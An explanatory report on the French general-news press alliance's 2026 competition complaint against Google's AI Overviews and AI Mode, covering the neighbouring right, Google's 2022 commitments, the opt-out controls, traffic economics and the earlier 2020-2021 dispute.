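# The French press alliance's 2026 complaint against Google's AI search summaries

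## The parties, the law and the search features in dispute

On 11 August 2026 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (the Alliance), the trade body of French general-news publishers, asked France's competition authority to make Google keep promises it made in 2022 about paying the press. In late July, Google had begun showing AI-written answers above the ordinary links in its French search results. The Alliance objects that Google did so without the publishers' permission or a dedicated payment, and that the answers deprive newspapers of readers, according to Landauro's Reuters report, *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI*.

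The case involves both the neighbouring right and competition law. The neighbouring right, which is similar to copyright, lets publishers demand payment from online services that reuse their articles. Competition law lets the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité) act against a firm that abuses great market power. The neighbouring right is relevant to the Autorité because a dominant platform may break competition law by avoiding payment for press content. The Autorité does not award damages for infringed rights, so a publisher seeking them would go to a civil court.

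### The press bodies

The associations of the national dailies, the regional and departmental dailies and the regional weeklies founded the Alliance in September 2018 as a union of press associations, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), which imposed temporary orders on Meta at the Alliance's request. The Alliance had more than 300 member newspapers in September 2025, and Duchêne's *Google AI summaries* gives nearly 300 at the time of the Google complaint. Its members include Le Figaro, Le Monde, Ouest-France, Le Parisien, Les Échos and L'Équipe, according to ATDb's *French Publishers File Complaint with Antitrust Authority Seeking AI Overview Compensation* (2026), an entry in an advertising-industry database.

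The alliance is legally an employers' association, according to Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the official business register. Its president, Marc Feuillée, also runs Le Figaro. Journalists have a separate interest, since the law entitles them to a share of what publishers collect. AFP's *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient* (2026) reports that their union, the Syndicat national des journalistes, complained in November 2026 that many of them had not yet received any of it.

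The Alliance's founding unions are all newspaper unions, so Landauro's description of it as representing newspapers and magazines is slightly imprecise. Consumer magazines have their own union, the SEPM, which has 80 member companies and nearly 500 print titles, according to a joint op-ed by press unions published in L'Homme Nouveau (2025). The SEPM was a complainant in its own name in the case that led to the Autorité's first orders against Google in 2020.

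The Alliance is easy to confuse with the Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP). *Related rights for newspaper publishers* (Blocman, 2026) describes the Alliance as a trade union for the general-news press and DVP as a collective management organisation for publishers' and agencies' neighbouring rights. Publishers entrust their rights to DVP, which licenses them and collects the money. DVP says it negotiates for 920 publications and more than 60 press agencies. By contrast, in its 2021 deal with Meta the Alliance negotiated a framework agreement, and each member then signed its own licence. The two bodies sign separate agreements with platforms and bring separate cases. In the Meta affair, DVP complained in July 2025 and the Alliance in September, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité imposes interim measures and orders Meta to negotiate* (2026).

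SPIIL, the union of independent online news publishers, many of which have no print edition, took its own position on Google's AI features. In GESTE's July statement, *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026), the trade bodies SPIIL, GESTE and the CPA protested that Google had not satisfactorily answered their questions about how it would use content and what publishers could refuse. The Alliance's August complaint was therefore made on behalf of a large part of the French press, certainly the best-known part, but other publishers have other representatives and may want different things.

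### What the Autorité can do

A firm may lawfully hold a dominant position, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article L. 420-2 of the French Commercial Code forbid it to abuse that position, for instance by imposing unfair terms on those who depend on it. A firm can also commit an abuse without formally breaking any other law if it uses a law contrary to its purpose without objective justification.

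To fine a firm for abuse, the Autorité must complete a full investigation in which it defines the market, establishes that the firm dominates it and shows that the conduct was abusive. The firm can argue that its conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim, or that the efficiencies outweigh the harm to competition. In either case, it must prove that the effects are proportionate, and the defence fails if less restrictive conduct would have achieved the same result. The Commercial Code caps the fine at 10% of the group's worldwide turnover. Within that cap, the Autorité considers the gravity and duration of the infringement, the firm's situation and any repetition.

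This process can take years, so the Code also provides for interim measures, which are temporary orders that hold until the final decision. The complainant must request them alongside a complaint on the substance. Under the test the Autorité de la concurrence applied to Meta, the standard of proof is lower, and the conduct must appear capable of being an abuse on the evidence so far. The conduct must also have caused serious and immediate harm to the economy as a whole, the sector, users or the complainant. Harm is immediate if the final decision would come too late to prevent or repair it. In assessing this, the Autorité considers how recent the conduct is.

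A complainant can meet the causation requirement for interim measures even if its business was already weak for reasons unrelated to the accused firm. The firm's conduct only has to contribute to the damage and be of a kind that could put the business in grave danger. A stricter rule would probably make interim measures unattainable for an industry that was shrinking long before the conduct began.

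If the conditions are met, the Autorité can suspend the conduct or order a return to the previous situation, but only as far as the urgency requires. In the Meta case, it refused the Alliance's request for a three-month deadline to reach a deal because it cannot legally force two parties to agree. It also refused to make Meta keep paying the old annual sum in the meantime, because setting even a provisional price would prejudge the negotiation. The Autorité can therefore order a platform to negotiate and hand over data, but it leaves the price to the parties.

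Commitments allow the Autorité and a firm to end a case by negotiation. The Autorité tells the firm its concerns about the firm's conduct, the firm offers commitments, and competitors and customers comment on them. If the commitments meet the concerns, the Autorité makes them binding and closes the case without finding that anyone broke the law. It did this with Google's commitments to the press in decision 22-D-13 of 21 June 2022.

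A firm that then breaks binding commitments or disobeys an interim order faces a fine under the same 10% ceiling. The Autorité can also attach to its orders a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The test for a breach matters most for the Alliance, because the Autorité asks whether the firm did what the text required and does not have to prove dominance and abuse again. A complainant who relies on an existing commitment therefore has much less to prove than one who starts from Article 102, provided the commitment covers the conduct. Both of Google's French fines over press content, €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024, were for disobeying earlier decisions.

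According to AFP, Senator Michel Laugier reminded the Senate in November 2026 that the press had received nothing from the €750 million, and asked the government to study whether publishers and agencies could receive part of future fines under a new law.

### The neighbouring right

Article 15 of the EU copyright directive of 17 April 2019 gives press publishers a right of their own in their publications. Before that, a newspaper that wanted to act against a search engine for copying extracts generally had to prove that it held the copyright in each article. France wrote the new right into national law with the act of 24 July 2019, which took effect that October and extends the right to press agencies.

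The French text, which the Ministère de la Culture reproduces, requires an online service to get the publisher's or agency's authorisation before reproducing a press publication or communicating it to the public, in whole or in part. Holders can transfer this right, license it or entrust it to a collecting society such as DVP.

A "press publication" is a collection of mainly journalistic writing, but it can include photographs and video. It must be an individual item in a periodical or regularly updated title, aim to inform the public, and appear under the editorial responsibility and control of a publisher or agency. Under the directive, the protection lasts two years from the 1 January after publication. Older articles are protected only by ordinary copyright.

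Under two relevant exceptions to the right, publishers cannot forbid hyperlinks or the use of single words or "very short extracts". French law says the exception for extracts must not undermine the effectiveness of the right, which happens in particular when an extract replaces the publication or spares the reader the need to consult it. Parliament wrote this limit in 2019 with search snippets in mind. The main legal dispute in the case is whether the right covers machine-written summaries.

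On payment, the act gives a base and a list of factors, and no rate. The base is the platform's revenue of every kind from exploiting the publications, direct or indirect, or a lump sum where that cannot work. Three factors then bear on the amount:

- what publishers and agencies invest in people, equipment and money
- how much the publications contribute to political and general information
- how much the online service uses them

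The list is open-ended, as the Sénat explained in a 2019 committee report, and excludes no type of press. Negotiators applying these criteria in good faith could arrive at very different sums, especially for "indirect" revenue. For example, a search page about a news event may carry no advertising but still bring a user back the next day to search for a hotel.

Only the platform has data on how often it displays articles and what it earns from doing so. The act therefore requires online services to give publishers all the information they need to assess the payment transparently. Much of the dispute since 2019 has been about this duty.

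Parliament has since strengthened it. A law adopted on 19 November 2026 lets Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator, order platforms to hand over the data and fine them up to 1% of worldwide turnover if they refuse. It also forbids platforms to make publications less visible during negotiations. If talks fail, Arcom can set the payment itself, which the Autorité cannot do. *Droits voisins* (Boero, 2026) singles out this power. The president promulgated the law, and it appeared in the official journal of 27 November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026). The law came more than three months after the Alliance's complaint, and Feuillée has pointed out that its value depends on whether the 2027 budget gives Arcom the means to apply it.

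### How Google makes an AI answer

PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic up to 38* (2026) reports that the complaint concerns two features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary links. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers* (2025), they were already available in more than 100 countries and carried advertisements. AI Mode is a conversational search that replaces the list of links with an AI answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions.

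In outline, an AI Overview comes about like this:

1. A user types a query, say "what did the council decide about parking charges". Google's software estimates whether an AI answer would be useful. For many queries it shows none.
2. The software searches Google's index, the store of web pages that its crawler has already visited and copied. It may split the query into several narrower ones and run them together.
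3. It selects relevant pages and feeds material from them, along with the query, to a language model. This step is called grounding.
4. The model generates a short answer that draws on the material.
5. Google attaches links to some of the source pages and places the whole above the ordinary results.

For an ordinary search result, Google only searches its index. It shows a page's headline, usually with a line or two of text, and a link. Most of the words are the publisher's and appear next to its name, but they are too few to tell the reader much about the subject. An AI Overview combines several pages in new wording that may match none of them. It is often long enough to answer the question, and readers then use the links mainly for checking. Google contends that the feature lets people ask more complex questions and discover new content, according to AFP's *French newspapers target Google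 over AI summaries*. An overview can replace a visit to the publisher's site in some searches and help people find new content in others.

Grounding and training raise different problems for a publisher. In training, a developer runs a very large body of text through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. The influence of any one article is spread across those parameters. The trained model does not retrieve the article when a user later asks a question, and there is usually no way to tell how much the article contributed to a given answer. Withdrawing the article afterwards does not remove its influence from a model already trained.

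Grounding does not change the model's parameters. The software fetches the article at the moment of the query, or shortly before, and the model uses its text to write the answer. This lets an AI Overview describe yesterday's council meeting even if the model's training ended months ago. Google can record which pages it used, and if a publisher withdraws a page, later answers can omit it. Grounding therefore fits the French payment rules better than training does, because Google could count "how much the service uses" an article. The Alliance's complaint is mainly about grounding. The European Commission's investigation, which opened in December 2025, also covers training.

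### What a search visit is worth

A news site earns money from a headline on Google only when somebody clicks it. The reader then sees advertisements, which advertisers commonly pay for by the thousand views, and a few readers reach a paywall and subscribe.

A newspaper that loses a given percentage of its clicks does not necessarily lose the same percentage of its income. A hypothetical regional newspaper receives 100,000 visits a month from Google. Each visitor sees six advertisements, and advertisers pay €5 per thousand views, so the visits bring in €3,000 from advertising. One visitor in 2,000 takes out a subscription worth €100 in its first year, which adds €5,000. The average visit is worth 8 cents. If AI answers absorb 30,000 visits and the lost visitors are typical, the paper loses €2,400. But people who wanted a single fact may be the least likely to subscribe. If none of the lost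 visitors would have subscribed, the paper loses only €900 in advertising.

Publishers' reporting costs stay the same however many people read an article, since a reporter still has to attend, for example, the council meeting it covers. Producing information costs press publishers about 45% of their turnover, and wages make up 77% of their total costs, according to a January 2026 study for Arcom and the culture ministry that the Autorité de la concurrence cites.

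The Autorité takes its advertising figures from the same study. Between 2019 and 2024, the French press's advertising revenue fell by about 5% a year on average, while that of search engines grew by 13% a year and that of social networks by 18%. Over the five years, the press lost nearly a quarter of its advertising revenue, and search engines increased theirs by more than 80%. A Senate report quoted by AFP covers a longer period, in which press advertising revenue fell from €3.1 billion in 2012 to €1.6 billion in 2025, also about 5% a year. These changes all came before Google launched AI Overviews in France, so they cannot show the summaries' effect, though they do show how little margin publishers have left.

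Combined sales of print and digital copies have also fallen, from 3.3 billion in 2019 to 2.6 billion in 2025. Digital copies made up 79% of paid circulation for the national dailies in 2025 but only 24% for the regional ones. A fall in search visits would presumably threaten the national dailies' larger base of digital subscriptions and the regional dailies' efforts to build up theirs.

Google also supplies a large share of visits to press sites. In its defence before the Autorité, Meta submitted that Google's share of this traffic had risen from 56% to 70% between January 2023 and June 2025. Meta, which had an interest in pointing to Google, was arguing that its own services sent publishers few readers. The Autorité responded that sending less traffic increases the harm, because publishers can then earn less from their content themselves. The Italian communications regulator takes this into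 account in its method for calculating fair payment, which starts from the platform's advertising revenue and deducts what the publisher earns from the visits the platform sends. Under that method, a search engine that answers more questions on its own page and sends publishers fewer readers would have less to deduct.

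## Google's French launch and the complaint of 11 August 2026

Google launched AI Overviews in France more than two years after the United States, where the feature was introduced in May 2024. On 26 March 2025, Google added Germany, Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Austria, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland. It left France out of both that expansion and the October 2025 expansion of AI Mode to more than 40 countries and territories, according to PPC Land (2026).

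Google did not announce that the summaries were unavailable in France. In May 2026 a traveller in France asked on Google's help forum why they had disappeared, and one of the forum's product experts blamed regional restrictions. Another 68 users indicated that they had the same question.

Sébastien Missoffe, who runs Google France, told AFP that regulatory hurdles had kept the features out and that Google believed it had cleared them (Drecksler, 2026, *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France*). These hurdles probably had to do with the press. EU-wide rules cannot explain why Google launched the features in Germany and Spain but held them back in France, whereas the 2022 commitments concern France alone. The trade bodies CPA, GESTE and SPIIL also think the commitments very probably delayed the launch. If they are right, Google's lawyers may have thought the commitments could apply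 to AI answers, though the lawyers may simply have wanted to avoid a third fine.

The Autorité's chair, Benoît Cœuré, had told journalists before the complaint that the regulator was already looking at AI Overviews, according to MLex's *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews*.

### The letter of 29 June and the launch

Google told French press publishers in a letter on 29 June 2026 that both features would arrive that summer, before the end of September. Ouest-France revealed the letter the same day. According to Senthor's *Google AI Overviews arrives in France in summer 2026* (2026), Google promised in the letter to let publishers control whether their content appeared in the AI features, give them figures on how often it did, and pay them under the neighbouring right. Senthor sells publishers software for controlling AI crawlers, so it has a reason to belittle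 Google's promises, but its account of the payment promise matches an AFP dispatch of 30 June. The web publisher sylvaindeaure (2026) quotes that dispatch in *Le jour d'après*. In it, Google wrote that the summaries would "also" give a right to payment.

Publishers therefore knew roughly three weeks before the launch that AI Overviews were coming and that Google accepted the principle of paying for them, but they did not know the exact date.

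Google launched both features in France on Wednesday 22 July. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president in charge of Search, announced on LinkedIn that people could use them on computers, phones and the Google app. She wrote that Google had designed them to support a thriving open web and was giving website owners control over how their content appeared. Google rolled the features out gradually, and French users saw the summaries under the label "Aperçu IA", according to Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026).

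In a Le Figaro article published the day before the launch, Marc Feuillée, the Alliance's president, said he would have liked a prior agreement. On launch day he called the feature a turning point that could profoundly disrupt part of the publishers' ecosystem, according to Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026). An executive at a regional newspaper group told AFP that the feature would cut the group's Google traffic by 30%. But the Guardian and Le Monde's English edition, whose readers already had AI Overviews, had seen no drop, according to sylvaindeaure's summary of the Le Figaro article.

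CPA, GESTE and SPIIL protested within hours. The CPA represents digital marketing businesses, GESTE about a hundred online publishers, and SPIIL 250 companies that publish 350 independent titles. In *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), they complained that they had learned of the launch at the same time as the public. Google had talked to publishers' representatives in the preceding days but had not given a launch date. Given the letter of 29 June, the complaint is about short notice of the exact date, which makes it weaker than it first sounds.

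The alliance's complaint about substance is stronger. Google had still not given it satisfactory answers about how opting out would affect a site's visibility and audience, or what guarantees publishers would have. The alliance also had no data on clicks from the AI features, so publishers could not make an informed choice about staying in. In its view, the opt-out dealt with only part of the problem, and Google still had to address the rest.

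The three bodies did not quite agree on what they wanted. Noella Boullay of the CPA said it did not want the features in France as long as Google used publishers' content without getting their consent or sharing the value with them. Laure de Lataillade of GESTE said only that the features needed transparency and respect for publishers' content and business models if they were to keep their promise to users. GESTE's position is close to the Alliance's, which is perhaps unsurprising, since GESTE's president, Bertrand Gié, runs the news division of the Figaro group and Feuillée is the group's chief executive.

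### What the Alliance alleges

The Alliance filed its complaint on 11 August, twenty days after the launch. Reporters have based their accounts of it mainly on the Alliance's public statement, which is shorter than a legal filing and written to persuade.

The Alliance objects to how Google introduced the new services, not to their launch as such. PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of the Alliance's version of events. In that version, Google began showing AI answers built partly from press articles before opening a transparent, good-faith negotiation. It then proposed that publishers update their existing licence contracts. Publishers who did not want to could withdraw their content through a technical setting, but they would lose visibility. The Alliance says Google presented publishers with a fait accompli.

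The Alliance concludes from this that Google disregarded the 2019 act, because it had no prior authorisation for the new use and offered no payment dedicated to it. The Alliance also concludes that Google broke the 2022 commitments, which bind the company until July 2027 to negotiate in good faith, transparently and without discrimination.

Authorisation and payment are separate grievances, and Google could settle one without the other. If a newspaper signed an updated licence in September and Google paid it in full for every summary since 22 July, Google would still have used its articles for several weeks before it agreed. This is why the Alliance insists on the word "prior". A publisher bargains from a weaker position once the service is running, because refusing means leaving a product that its competitors are already in.

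A publisher could do nothing, besides signing the updated licence or withdrawing, the only two options the Alliance describes. Google includes every site in its AI features by default, so that publisher would stay in the summaries. It is unclear from the public accounts what Google would owe the publisher, and under which contract. The default supports the allegation of a fait accompli, since even a publisher that was still negotiating would be supplying the service.

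As evidence of harm, the Alliance cites an estimate by the regulator Arcom that AI summaries reduced publishers' traffic by 33% to 38% in European markets that already had the summaries.

The publishers say they are willing to supply their content to AI services if they can negotiate the authorisation and are paid in line with the value it helps to create. Feuillée argues for payment on the grounds that AI answers would not draw on journalism unless it had considerable value. This is a good argument that Google should pay something, but it does little to establish how much, because many of the pages behind a given answer come from sites outside the press.

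### What the Alliance asks the Autorité to do

AFP and Duchêne report that the Alliance wants the Autorité to make Google respect the 2022 commitments. Landauro reports for Reuters that the Alliance wants a decision similar to the one against Meta, in which the Autorité ordered Meta to propose a payment plan and resume talks.

The two accounts are compatible if Landauro is describing the result the Alliance hopes for and AFP is describing the legal basis. Enforcing a commitment to negotiate in good faith could well mean ordering Google to resume negotiations, which is roughly what the Autorité did to Meta. But the procedures differ, since the Alliance would have to show serious and immediate harm to get interim measures like those against Meta, but not to enforce Google's commitments.

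None of the news reports mentions a request for interim measures against Google, so it is unknown whether the Alliance made one. PPC Land writes that the Alliance was using "the same statutory instrument" against a second platform, which might suggest that it did. But the same article also says the complaint differs from other cases because it relies on commitments that already bind Google. The Alliance's quoted words clearly support only a request to enforce the 2022 commitments.

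The Alliance appears to want Google to negotiate a separate price for the new use, under threat of fines from the Autorité. No report describes a request to switch off AI Overviews or to fix a particular sum. A request to suspend the features would also be hard to reconcile with the Alliance's statement that it does not want to stop innovation.

### Google's reply

Google did not answer Reuters immediately, but it replied to other media within a day. It said it had reassessed how it pays the press, to take proper account of "the display of protected content within AI Overviews and AI Mode", as quoted by Duchêne. It also told the broadcaster Franceinfo that publishers could choose whether to appear in these features.

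Google probably made its payment proposal before the complaint of 11 August and described it to the public only afterwards, so the complaint is unlikely to have produced it. Google had promised payment in its letter of 29 June, and the Alliance's own account includes an offer to update the licence. *Google says it compensates French press for use in AI Overviews* (Hirst, 2026) reports that Google said it had informed publishers how it would compensate them and was surprised that they had filed a complaint. Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026) could easily lead readers to conclude that the complaint produced the new payment method, because its headline presents the method as something Google announced after the complaint.

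Both sides say that Google approached publishers about the AI features and offered terms, but they disagree about whether this amounted to a negotiation. Google seems to have thought it enough to tell publishers how it would calculate their payment. The Alliance thinks Google should have negotiated the method with publishers before using their articles. According to sylvaindeaure, the launch came in the middle of negotiations. CPA, GESTE and SPIIL acknowledge exchanges in the days before it but deny that Google had opened "real negotiations". The record of these talks, which neither side has made public, would matter a great deal to the Autorité.

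The news reports of Google's reply give no rate, formula or total, so it is hard to tell whether the revised method would bring publishers more money. Suppose Google paid a group of newspapers €10 million a year, divided according to how often each title appeared in search results. If it also began counting appearances in AI Overviews, each newspaper's share would change but the total would still be €10 million. If it instead paid a fixed amount per appearance, the new appearances would increase the total. Google could truthfully describe either arrangement as taking AI Overviews into account, but only payment per appearance would come close to the "dedicated" remuneration that the Alliance demands.

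sylvaindeaure raises a related worry. Payments under the neighbouring right depend partly on publishers' audiences, he writes, so if AI answers reduce those audiences they will also reduce the compensation. This would be true of any part of the payment that Google calculates from visits. Google's phrase about the "display" of content points to a measure that need not fall when readers stop clicking, but one phrase in a press statement is thin evidence about a contract.

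Google can also point to its existing agreements on neighbouring rights. According to a Sénat report, it says it has signed more than 500, covering nearly 450 publications and 280 publishers and agencies. Several news reports give the figure as 450 publishers, but they seem to confuse publishers with publications. These agreements show that Google is not refusing to pay the press, and the Alliance does not claim that it is. But they were written for a search engine that showed headlines and short extracts, so they do not settle what an AI answer is worth.

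Google also defends the AI features more broadly, arguing that they are good for users and can be good for websites. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, which Google published on 3 June 2026, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than a billion for AI Mode, and said that people were more satisfied with Search and searched more often. Google said it had put more links inside the answers, added previews of the linked sites, and introduced labels that point readers to publications they subscribe to. These changes could help a newspaper with loyal readers, but the post gave no figures for how many people click on the links. According to PPC Land, Google has argued elsewhere that the summaries mostly replace shallow visits and still send websites the readers with a stronger interest. If so, publishers would lose proportionally less revenue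 than traffic, and Google could strengthen its case by giving them the data to check this.

### How the opt-out works

Google's claim that publishers have a choice rests on a setting in Search Console, where website owners monitor and manage how Google treats their sites. *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the setting, describes three options. Owners can include their site in the AI features (the default), exclude it, or let part of the site inherit the choice made for a larger part.

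If a site's owner opts out, Google stops using its pages for grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, its personalised feed of articles. Google also stops linking to the site in these features, so the site receives no visits from them. Google says the change generally takes a few days. Once it goes live, content should disappear within one or two days, or somewhat later where Google still holds stored copies.

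Google also says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal, so an excluded newspaper should keep its place among the ordinary links. Until 2026, publishers had no such option. An instruction called nosnippet kept their text out of AI Overviews but also removed the text under their ordinary links, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains.

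The new setting does not affect training. To opt out of that, a publisher can add a Google-Extended instruction to robots.txt, the file that sets rules for crawlers on a website. This stops Google from using the publisher's pages to train future Gemini models, including the ones that write the answers in Search. It also stops grounding in the separate Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers, but it does not keep pages out of AI Overviews.

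| Setting | What it withdraws | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | Ordinary search results and training |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search results |
| nosnippet | The page's text in AI Overviews and under its ordinary link | The ordinary link itself |
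| noindex | The page from Google Search as a whole | Nothing in Search |

Even if a site uses both the Search control and Google-Extended, Google may use the site's content to run Search in general, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages.

According to Google's help page, a publisher can apply the Search control to a single directory, but PPC Land reports that it works for a whole domain and cannot exclude single directories or pages. Google's page says the control applies to a "property", the part of a site that the owner has registered in Search Console. A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as blog.example.com, or every address that begins with a given prefix, such as example.com/business/. Each part inherits the setting of the part above it until its owner sets it separately.

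A newspaper could keep its main site in the AI features and exclude its investigations if all the investigations have addresses beginning with example.fr/enquetes/. Many sites are not organised this way. A paper that puts its exclusive stories and its rewritten agency copy in the same section cannot exclude one without the other. Controls for individual pages are due on 3 March 2027 under the British rule that led Google to introduce the setting, but the rule does not oblige Google to offer them in France.

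By contrast, publishers could already apply Google-Extended to a whole site or to individual directories, as Google told the World Intellectual Property Organization.

It is also unclear how many French publishers could use the Search control when AI Overviews arrived. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) shows that the control took effect on 17 June, at first for British sites only, and that its help page was online by 25 June. PPC Land dates the documentation to 20 July, two days before the French launch, which makes it look more like a preparation for France than the earlier dates suggest. The control began to appear on accounts outside Britain in July, and Google's help page describes it as available to "a subset of website owners" while testing continues. Google may have given it to every French newspaper by 22 July, as its letter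 to publishers suggests, but the public documentation does not confirm this. Google told Franceinfo that publishers can choose, but this is true only for those with access to the setting.

### The choice for a daily newspaper

"If we exclude ourselves, we lose on every front," an unnamed publisher told Le Figaro, according to sylvaindeaure. When a newspaper withdraws, Google still shows an AI answer without that newspaper's articles. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will remain available and may resemble the excluded site's own.

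A hypothetical daily newspaper used to receive 20,000 visits a month from searches on which Google now shows an AI Overview. The overview halves these visits to 10,000, including 1,000 through links inside it. If the paper opts out, Google writes the overview from competitors' articles. Most readers who were satisfied with the old summary will be satisfied with the new one, so the 10,000 lost visits do not come back. The paper also loses the 1,000 visits from the links, which leaves it with 9,000, and it loses any payment that depends on its appearing in the overview.

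If only one newspaper has the results of an investigation, however, its withdrawal may leave Google without enough material for an answer, and curious readers would have to click. This advantage lasts until other sites report the findings, which may take only minutes for an important story.

If all the dailies withdrew together, Google would have far less recent French news to summarise. But each paper would do better by staying in while the others left, because it would have the links to itself. This gives publishers a reason to want a collective negotiation, and it is why an individual opt-out does not answer the Alliance's complaint that they lack bargaining power. The Alliance has enough members for a joint refusal to be noticeable, although a boycott by competitors might itself raise competition problems.

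Others outside France have reached similar conclusions about an individual publisher's choice to opt out. Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue in an academic paper that an opt-out would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them meaningful choice, Search Engine Journal reports. Davies was an engineer at Google until 2022. Rahul Jain, who runs a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, also thinks most publishers would hurt themselves by opting out. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the hypothetical daily's figures support his view.

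Opting out may also affect a news site's place in Top Stories, the row of recent news articles that Google often shows in search results. Google has started to place this row inside some AI Overviews. NewzDash, a company that sells visibility tracking to publishers, found it there in 15.5% of the American results with Top Stories that it tracked and 17.46% of the British ones, with no second row elsewhere on the page. Its founder, John Shehata, infers that a publisher who opts out will probably vanish from the row in these cases. Google has not confirmed this, NewzDash has not published its sample sizes, and neither figure is for France. The question still matters to daily newspapers deciding whether to opt out, because they compete in Top Stories for readers of the day's news.

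Publishers also cannot easily find out what the AI features are worth to them. Google's new performance report shows how often a site's pages appear in AI answers, broken down by page, country, device and date. It omits clicks and search terms, and it combines AI Overviews with AI Mode. Because the setting is reversible, a newspaper could exclude itself for a month and compare its total traffic, but traffic also varies from month to month with the news and the number of people searching for it.

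This weakens Google's argument that publishers have a choice, but does not defeat it. Since June 2026, a publisher that cares more about controlling its work than about traffic has been able to keep it out of AI answers and remain in Search. But the Alliance's members want to remain in the answers on terms they have negotiated, and the setting does not let them do that.

### Developments since August

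As of 5 December 2026, there were no public reports that the Autorité had acted on the complaint or that Google and the Alliance had settled. The Autorité may nonetheless be investigating, since authorities can question companies for months without announcing it.

On 29 October the CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, joined by the magazine union SEPM and the specialist-press federation FNPS, announced a separate complaint to the European Commission about the same two features. The Alliance did not sign it. *Google AI Overview* (Burnod, 2026) reported the announcement the next day. The five bodies have not published the complaint or any traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They say they will give the Commission the documents and grievances they have collected since the French launch, so the monitoring that three of them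 promised in July has apparently produced some material.

Like the Alliance's, their complaint concerns lost visits and lack of control. It could also cover websites that are not press publications, since the CPA's members are marketing businesses and GESTE's include music platforms and mobile services. The neighbouring right and the 2022 commitments do little for such sites.

Google has meanwhile been signing voluntary deals. In October it said that its licensing programme, News AI, was paying more than 400 publications worldwide. *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens* (Lecaussin, 2026) argues that this announcement and another on links are worth more than fifteen years of litigation. The deals show that Google will pay for news in AI products where no authority has ordered it to. They are less reassuring to a French publisher without one, because Google can decline a voluntary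 contract, whereas the 2022 commitments oblige it to negotiate.

Those commitments expire in July 2027, about eleven months after the Alliance complained. In early December, about seven months remained. If the Autorité takes much longer, it could perhaps still punish a past breach, but an order to negotiate under the commitments would apply for only a short time.

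## The 2020 order to negotiate and the 2021 fine

The commitments the Alliance relies on came out of a dispute that began a month before the neighbouring right took effect in France. On 25 September 2019, Google announced on its blog that it would stop showing previews of European press publishers' content in France unless a publisher asked it to, and that it would not pay for the previews.

Google gave publishers three tags they could add to a page's code to set the maximum length of a text extract, the size of a thumbnail photograph and the length of a video preview. From 24 October, when the law took effect, Google would show only a headline and link for publishers that did nothing. Google's instructions said that publishers using the tags to allow previews were licensing them for free. Google kept showing headlines without permission because it considered them too short for the new right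 to cover.

Google presented its refusal to pay as a general principle of search. "We sell ads, not search results," said Richard Gingras, its vice-president for news, according to Engadget.

### Why publishers agreed

By 24 October, 28 of the 30 French news sites with the largest audiences had installed the tags, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020* (2020). In December the Alliance found the tags on 123 of 199 sites. Most of the other 76 belonged to regional weeklies that were still moving online or mainly offered PDFs of the printed paper. Excluding these weeklies, more than 90% of the sites had the tags. Publishers also wrote to Google that they were not giving up their claim to payment, but the letters did not lead to talks.

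Of the sites that allowed extracts, 86.6% set no limit on their length. Google had previously kept extracts to about 300 characters, but it could now, in principle, reproduce whole articles from these sites on its results pages without paying. Google told the Autorité that it did not treat the tag as a substitute for a content licence, and that publishers who set no limit were trusting it to choose a length that would make people click. The Autorité considered this irrelevant because Google appeared to have imposed the free licence.

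Publishers agreed because they were afraid of losing visits. The few that held out, some of them for only a day or a few days, reported heavy losses:

- La Voix du Nord lost about 33% of its traffic from Google between 24 and 27 October.
- The La Dépêche group lost more than half of its visits from search engines on 24 October, compared with the month's average.
- The Sun, whose owner News Corp could afford to refuse because France is a small market for it, had 43% fewer clicks by early December but only 8% fewer page views.

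Le Figaro found in tests that links without a photograph or description received about half as many clicks as links with them. Search supplied about half of the site's traffic, so Le Figaro estimated that it could lose a quarter of its online audience.

These figures come from publishers, who had an interest in showing large losses, and the first two cover very short periods. Google's internal experiment found that extracts raised traffic from Google to press sites by only about 7%. Part of the gap may arise because a newspaper that loses its extracts while others keep theirs also loses readers to them. This had happened in Germany, where a group of publishers refused Google a free licence for extracts. Their daily visits fell by 8% as readers went to competitors that had agreed, and one publisher granted the licence after two weeks.

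The culture ministry described the publishers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each had a reason to grant the widest possible licence for fear that the others would. The Autorité agreed, but thought publishers would lose traffic even if they all refused together. It relied partly on studies Google had submitted about Spain, where total visits to news sites fell by 5.3% to 14% after Google closed its news service there in 2014.

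The parties disputed how much the publishers depended on Google. The complainants' data on 32 titles showed that search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the visits that came from other sites, and two-thirds on average. Nearly all of the search visits came from Google. Google's economists put its share at 31.5%, but they counted all visits, including those from readers who went straight to a newspaper's site, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

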